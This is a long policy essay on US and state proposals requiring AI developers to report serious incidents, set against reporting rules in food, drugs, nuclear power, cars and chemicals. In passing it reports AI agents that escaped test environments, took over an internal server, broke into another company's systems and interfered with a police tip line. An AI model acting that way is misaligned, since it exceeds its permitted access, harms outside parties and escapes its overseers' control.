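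That change would probably have covered OpenAI's discovery on July 5 that its agents had taken over an internal server. If the 72 hours ran from discovery, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report, since the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

The FRONTIER Act covers models above 10^26 operations and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, the law could cover a shrinking share of the most capable models. The Act also gives the office in charge little legal basis. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write most of the rules.

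Fines under the FRONTIER Act could reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that filed a report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue over violations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), does little besides require reports, and it has the widest trigger. The Commerce Department would choose the covered models by what they can do, which avoids the problem with counting operations. Developers would have to report a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon or attack important software, even if it had done neither.

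The bill also covers near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious incidents. For example, it would require a report if an agent tried to disable a hospital's network and failed because the servers happened to be offline for repairs. It would also cover evidence that a model had, without prompting, shown it could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's November disclosure about accelerating research might not have qualified, because the company based it on what it expected from future models.

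In exchange, Moran offers developers generous protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company in court, and no government could use the information to regulate or penalise the company, except to enforce the reporting duty. Victims could still sue with evidence from elsewhere. The protection resembles that for railway accident reports but goes further, because a state attorney general who learned of a violation only from a report could not act on it. A company that withheld a report could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

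On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a separate bill requiring a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, and companies that ignored the order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide which companies, models and security incidents the bill covers. The bill is mainly about control, but officials would need to be told about an emergency to order a shutdown in time.

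### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has presented itself as the developer most willing to accept regulation, so its leaked draft bill caused unusual anger. The draft, as Politico described it, places the reporting duty on outside evaluators, whom the developers may pay. An evaluator would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government could block a model only for a risk of that size, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

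A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not have reached that level. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. He also fears that Congress would lose interest in the subject after passing a weak law.

A government can receive a report without gaining any power to act on it, so clear limits on when it may block a model don't require a narrow reporting duty. Anthropic has reason to want such limits after its experience with export controls in June.

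Anthropic told Politico that the draft bill reflected proposals it had been making publicly since June. After the backlash, it admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Preemption divides the supporters of reporting

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants mandatory incident reports. Its president, Brad Carson, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026) that the public's knowledge of a serious incident "should not depend on a company choosing to disclose". He points out that airlines and banks already have to report, and he also wants AI companies to preserve their logs. Yet in June ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, days before she released a draft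 that included a reporting duty.

Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He worries that it would stop states from responding to new dangers while Congress is deadlocked. Fiefia made the same point to the December panel, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

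Trahan's office answered that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. This trade-off looks better under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft, because the federal trigger would be wider than the states'. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the newer preemption clause as a response to criticism of the first. But if the Act passed soon, it could stop California from adopting the broader incident reporting that the governor's advisers recommended in November.

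The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress. Alan Butler of EPIC would accept a national law that matched the strongest state protections, with courts settling any direct conflicts. Schruers says preemption "for its own sake" is not the goal. A strong federal reporting duty that states could add to in an emergency might satisfy most of them, though the industry would object to the emergency exception.

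Moran's bill has a reporting duty and no preemption clause, and it has not become law either. That is weak evidence that something other than preemption blocks reporting, because only a few per cent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, and this one was barely five months old in early December. It also gives companies no relief from state rules, which removes their main reason to support it.

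### Lobbying and election money

AI developers have spent much more on politics as legislation has multiplied. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson helps lead that group too, so the most vocal advocates of reporting also have ties to an AI developer.

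On these figures, one side's committees raised about six times as much as Anthropic gave the other side, though both had additional donors and the campaign had months left. The money may make legislators wary of sponsoring strict bills. But it can't be the only influence on them, because the Senate rejected the industry's favourite proposal, a ban on state AI laws, by a margin of 98 votes.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

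On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI may have learned from its accident. It had just found out that a model can harm outsiders before release, a risk that existing law largely overlooks. It also accepted some restrictions that no law imposed, including pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. However, it had already backed the New York and Illinois laws, so its position began to change before the breach.

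Another reading is that rules favour large firms. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers, because newcomers would have to pay for the same staff and monitoring. OpenAI's 2025 letter supports that argument. Kimura added that the safeguards may also be necessary.

The argument that regulation protects incumbents from start-ups is weaker for these laws than for regulation in general. SB 53 imposes no duties on a start-up unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a start-up that can do that has already raised an enormous amount of money. The laws are more likely to hurt OpenAI's large rivals. OpenAI has already paid for better monitoring, so it gains if they have to pay for it too, whether or not it sincerely wants the rule.

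OpenAI asked for a law that would define serious incidents as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition covers the Hugging Face breach, which was already widely known. It probably doesn't cover the takeover of OpenAI's own server on July 5, which was a warning before the breach. It probably doesn't cover a false tip to the police or an incomplete visa application either.

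The Next Web reports that OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws eventually become the national standard. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, was skeptical of the industry's new support for regulation, noting that some of the companies now asking for it had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

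None of these proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after July 23, when the House referred it to two committees. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), and Lehane expects a national law in the first part of the year. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. But his administration has been demanding incident reports since October, so it would have trouble opposing the reporting duty on principle. It could more easily object to other parts of the bill.

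## Whether the comparison with these industries is fair

All five explanations assume that the gap in reporting duties needs explaining, which many opponents of new rules dispute. If an AI model isn't comparable to a drug or a reactor, it isn't odd that its developer has fewer reporting duties.

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2023, he asked a festival audience whether they would board an untested plane, then told them that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems", according to Fortune (2023).

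Russell was right about reporting duties in the United States at the time. A factory that made packaged chicken sandwiches had to register with the FDA and report within 24 hours if it found listeria in sandwiches it had shipped. No federal or state law required developers of advanced AI models to report comparable dangers. His remark is less accurate now that California and the EU require some reports. Sandwiches are also less regulated than he implied. New recipes don't need approval, the FDA may not know about some of the ingredients, and sandwich shops don't have to file the 24-hour reports because restaurants are exempt from registration.

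How much an industry is regulated is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The Government Accountability Office used to point out that the Department of Agriculture inspected makers of packaged open-faced ham sandwiches every day, while the FDA inspected makers of the same sandwich with two slices of bread about once every five years. So heavier oversight of food doesn't show that AI needs as much. AI's need for oversight depends on whether the hazards are alike and whether reports help to reduce them.

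### Harm that depends on use

The main objection to the comparison is that an AI model is a general-purpose tool. The same model can write a poem, read an X-ray or help a thief write convincing emails, and the danger depends on the use. On this view, the hospital regulator should deal with the X-rays and the police with the thief. Lorica (2026) takes roughly this position in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, preferring to apply existing laws within each industry.

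People who want much stricter rules accept part of this argument. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, objects to computing thresholds partly because the risks of AI depend heavily on where people use it. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing those of frontier models. That is a reason to have rules for both developers and the industries that use AI, since a hospital and a developer see different failures.

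The objection is weaker for failures that happen before anyone uses the model. LawAI (2026) counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that had announced serious containment failures in the weeks before late August. When an agent escapes from a test, there is no customer and often no industry regulator. AI systems interfered with a German wiki, a software library and a police tip line, which otherwise have little in common.

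Governments regulate other general-purpose products at the source. Chlorine is used to disinfect drinking water and make plastic pipes, and it has been used as a weapon, but a plant must report a large leak regardless of how its customers planned to use the gas. An essay in Lawfare makes a similar point about aviation, where the government approves new aircraft designs and also regulates pilots, maintenance and landing.

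Regulating only the uses can also be just as onerous as regulating models, and often much more so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Thousands of hospitals, banks and schools might each have to investigate a fault that the developer could have described once. The essay favours regulating the company as a whole, as governments do in finance and insurance.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers rules for domestic uses of AI broadly feasible, but thinks the structure of global competition weakens traditional ways of regulating its development. Like the argument about competition with China, this objection is weaker against reporting duties than against limits on what developers build. But an American reporting duty would probably produce very little information about models that foreign companies train abroad.

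### What sector regulators already hear

Several regulators receive reports about AI in their fields. Most of the rules in the table cover a type of product or company and apply whether or not AI caused the problem.

| Field | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | A crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag | 5 days | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
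| Medical devices | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | Usually 30 days | FDA |
| Banks | A computer-security incident that seriously disrupts the bank's services | 36 hours | The bank's federal regulator |
| Stock exchanges | A disruption or intrusion in core trading systems | Immediately, with written notice within 24 hours | SEC |

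The rule for cars is the most relevant because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote it specifically for automated driving. Its 2021 order covers a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting because the software handed control back to the driver just before the collision. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes until the agency extended the deadline to five days in June 2025. They report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly.

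In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to the agency under the order left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. The reporting duty didn't prevent the omission, but it let the government punish it. The government would find it much harder to punish an AI developer that left a similar detail out of a voluntary report.

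The claim that AI companies report almost nothing is weaker for those that sell cars or medical devices, which have to report some problems to regulators. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually a supplier to the company that has to report. The FDA might learn that a diagnostic tool missed several tumours, but not that a bank and an insurer had trouble with the same version of the underlying model. No federal agency is responsible for comparing reports to find such shared problems.

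### Whether AI is more like ordinary software

American software companies generally don't have to tell the government about bugs. *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, defends a light-touch approach like the one the United States took to the internet. *The high price of regulating AI*, an R Street Institute commentary, attributes a similar principle to the institute's Adam Thierer. Under that principle, companies should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and narrow laws should deal with particular abuses.

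AI models resemble software in some ways. Developers update them often and can copy them at very little cost, and most of the models' mistakes are trivial. Requiring developers to report every wrong answer would be as pointless as requiring them to report every web browser crash.

However, an AI model can do things a browser doesn't, such as look for a way out of its test environment and then break into another company's servers. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, because they don't write the steps it follows as programmers do for ordinary software. By the summer of 2026, the threat was concrete enough to meet much of Thierer's condition, at least for computer intrusions.

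The exemption for ordinary software is also shrinking. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts, from phone apps to baby monitors. From September 11, 2026, it requires manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. So treating AI as ordinary software would not necessarily exempt it from reporting duties.

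*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, treats the early internet's neglect of security as a warning. Its other historical cases include tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies hid known harms from the public. These may be better comparisons for a reporting law than the food industry, because such a law concerns what a company knows and others don't.

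### Watching a few companies informally

Few companies train frontier models, so officials could plausibly keep in touch with all of them. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some of these models by agreement with the developers, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Such contacts can be quick and frank, and engineers can explain a strange result without a lawyer approving every sentence.

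They also depend on who is in office and how well the two sides get along. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) describes the government's handling of Anthropic's models that summer as "ad hoc, deal-by-deal reactions" without a clear standard or predictable process. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests that this approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI". Both papers come from institutions that usually distrust regulation, which makes their preference for clear rules more significant.

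The small number of frontier AI developers is a better argument for a formal reporting duty than against one. US companies run commercial reactors at fewer than 60 sites, and the NRC has inspectors at every one, but it still requires written reports. These reports let an engineer in another state, or an official who joins ten years later, find out what happened. With only a few AI developers, an agency could also read every report, which the FDA can hardly do with two million a year.

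A compromise would be to let the industry run its own regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the administration and the companies might agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and must report certain violations of securities law to it within 30 days of concluding that they committed them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow private checks eventually, but only if the government approved the checkers and could step in when they failed.

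### Grouping AI with reactors and dangerous pathogens

Some researchers think AI belongs with the most closely watched industries. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a paper from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, Ortega (2025) calls an industry "security-critical" if its worst accident or attack could kill at least thousands of people within months. He puts nuclear power, aviation, research on dangerous biological agents and frontier AI in this group.

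For nuclear power, Ortega cites a 1975 government study whose worst case was 3,000 early deaths and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer. For biology, he cites an estimate that a pathogen escaping from a laboratory could kill tens of millions. For AI, he relies on experts' warnings about biological weapons, attacks on power grids and loss of control, and he concedes that the models on sale in March 2025 didn't appear to pose much danger. The break-ins of 2026 make the warnings about cyberattacks more believable, but we can't infer from them how likely thousands of deaths are. Someone who puts that probability near zero has little reason to accept the classification.

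The older industries' reporting duties have never closely matched the number of deaths they cause. For years, the usual official estimate was that contaminated food killed about 3,000 Americans a year, while no one has shown that radiation from a US commercial reactor has killed any member of the public. Yet the nuclear industry has much stricter reporting rules. Legislators and regulators were evidently thinking about the harm that could happen, so asking for reports from an industry that has caused few deaths isn't unusual.

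Ortega's proposal includes a reporting trigger that doesn't require listing incidents in advance. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case" explaining why it is safe enough. If the developer then discovered an event that weakened a claim in that document, it would have to tell the government within 24 hours. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a programmer without security training find and exploit a serious flaw in real software. If a customer with no such training used the model to do that, the developer would have to report it, even if the customer never attacked anyone.

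The proposal resembles the written limits on a nuclear plant, except that the developer would choose the claims and might keep them vague. It also covers only models that are already public, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use. As written, it would not have covered an escape by an unreleased model, the kind of event that best supports his comparison with a leaking laboratory.

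### The difficulties of an FDA for AI

Another worry is that the comparison leads to the wrong institution. Third Way's August 2026 memo *Check Before Launch* draws on the long American practice of checking risky products before sale and calls for mandatory vetting of frontier models. The AI Now Institute, though sympathetic to strong regulation, has examined why an FDA for AI would be hard to build.

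An AI regulator modeled on the FDA would have to know which companies it regulates. Drug companies identify themselves when they ask to market a drug, but no comparable step exists for AI. If the regulator covered every company that builds an AI system for its own use, it would cover retailers such as Walmart. It would also overlap with agencies that already supervise particular uses of AI, including the FDA itself.

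Agencies also have few opportunities to keep an AI product off the market, whereas the FDA can block a drug. One example the institute gives is the certification that cloud services need before they can hold federal data, but this requirement doesn't apply to the industry generally. The institute fears that if agencies can't block products, the largest companies would treat fines as an ordinary business expense.

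The agency might also become too close to the industry. The institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the companies every five years and then reports to them on whether it met its deadlines. An AI regulator would have another conflict of interest, because it would probably have to rent computers for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell AI.

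Most of these difficulties concern approval more than reporting, and a law can name a few developers without settling whether a company like Walmart counts as one. Industry influence is a more serious objection because it applies to reporting too: an agency friendly to industry can ignore reports as easily as it can approve bad products. New York will charge large developers the cost of running its law, so it should avoid giving them a say in how its office spends the money.

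### How much reporting systems miss

Even if the comparison is fair, it is a poor reason to copy reporting systems that don't work. The most discouraging evidence comes from drug reporting. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, searched for every study that estimated how many drug reactions went unreported. In such studies, researchers look intensively for reactions, for instance by reviewing patients' records, then check how many had reached the local, regional or national reporting system.

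The review found 37 studies from 12 countries. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, or six reports for every 100 drug reactions, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions often went unreported too. Studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs had a median of 85%. In general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for more serious ones, but in hospitals it was still 95% for the more serious ones.

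Later studies show that the reporting rate varies widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. Depending on the reaction, the number of reports ranged from zero to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. A ratio above 100% means that the two sets of records didn't count the same things, so these figures are rough. Under-reporting appeared smaller when the patient died.

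The 94% figure mostly describes under-reporting by doctors and other health workers, who in many countries report voluntarily, so it doesn't measure how often drug companies break the law. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) calls under-reporting a major limitation of the voluntary system, and the earlier review it updated had linked under-reporting strongly to health workers' knowledge and attitudes. A company can meet every deadline and still report very little if doctors don't tell it about adverse reactions.

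*Why are there deadly drugs?* cites documented cases in which drug companies reported reactions to their drugs but disguised the nature of those reactions. A regulator that receives such a report can still misunderstand the danger.

These results suggest that AI developers are more likely to know about incidents in their own tests than about those involving customers. If a customer's agent causes trouble, the developer may not know unless someone reports it, just as a drug company may not know about a reaction unless a doctor reports it. If an agent escapes from the developer's own test, the evidence should be in the developer's logs, so the report doesn't depend on an outsider finding time to make it. Reporting of internal incidents could therefore be far more complete than reporting of drug reactions, provided that someone reads the logs.

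An incomplete reporting system can also be useful. In 1999, US health officials recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in babies, from roughly 1.5 million doses. Later research confirmed the link and put the risk at about one extra case for every 10,000 babies vaccinated. Fifteen reports were enough because the condition was rare and easy to recognise. An AI agent breaking out of a test may be distinctive enough for a few reports to reveal a problem, but a slight increase in fraud would not be.

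### Whether publishing emissions reduced them

The Toxics Release Inventory's public yearly figures allow a better test of whether reporting changes what companies do. Reported releases of the original core chemicals fell by about 46% between 1988 and 1999. Many supporters of disclosure credit the inventory, though companies also faced stricter pollution laws in those years, and some production moved abroad.

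Studies of the stock market give more direct evidence. The economist James Hamilton found that listed companies in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut emissions more than others in their industries. This suggests that publicity put pressure on them, although these companies may also have differed from their rivals in other ways.

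Some of the reported improvement may not have been real. Plants that fall below the reporting threshold drop out of the data even if they still pollute. Lori Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' figures with air-quality monitor readings and found that large reported cuts didn't always match them. The reported cuts in lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful.

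The inventory probably reduced emissions, but by less than the drop in the raw totals. AI reports would have the same two weaknesses, because developers would count their own incidents and some could fall below a computing threshold for reporting. A regulator would also have no equivalent of an air monitor to check the reports against, unless it inspected logs or collected complaints from the companies that AI agents attack.

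### What a report costs

Phone notifications from nuclear plants, which take half an hour, are among the quickest reports to make. The EPA has estimated that a full inventory form on one chemical takes about 36 hours.

CISA's planned rule on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure offers a rough guide to what event reports might cost. In 2024 the agency estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, including $1.4 billion for companies, and would lead to about 210,000 reports. That is about $6,700 per report for companies and $12,400 in total. These averages include the cost of learning the rule and keeping records, so a report alone would cost less, but an escaped AI agent could be much harder to investigate than a typical cyberattack.

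A developer with revenue of $30 billion that filed 100 reports a year at $6,700 each would spend $670,000, or about 0.002% of its revenue. If each report cost a hundred times as much, the total would be $67 million, or about 0.2%. A small developer would notice the higher cost, but the paperwork alone is unlikely to slow a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

Reporting has other drawbacks that are harder to measure. Engineers can't fix a fault while they are writing a report about it, and regulators can waste years on reports they learn nothing from, as the FDA found with cancer-drug trials. The R Street commentary warns that broad compliance duties can keep companies from trying experiments. Nobody can count those experiments directly, though a duty to report an escape should discourage fewer of them than a requirement to get permission first.

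### Transparency as a starting point

In his October 2026 report for AEI, a conservative think tank, John Bailey accepts that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and concludes that required transparency is "the right starting point". A law that prescribed a particular kind of test environment could be out of date within a year, but a requirement to report whenever an agent escaped from its environment would still make sense after engineers had replaced that environment. Bailey adds that transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments.

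Requiring disclosure is a good answer to people who think AI is too new to regulate, but a weaker one to those who want enforceable safety standards, because a developer can honestly disclose a weak safeguard and go on using it. Evidence from the chemical inventory suggests that disclosure improves behaviour most when outsiders can compare companies and penalise the worse ones.

Current state laws only partly allow investors and customers to compare developers' safety records. Customers can read developers' safety frameworks, but each company describes its practices in its own terms. Incident counts would be easier to compare, but California's yearly summaries will omit company names. The omission protects companies that report candidly, though investors and customers won't be able to tell which developers repeatedly lose control of their agents.
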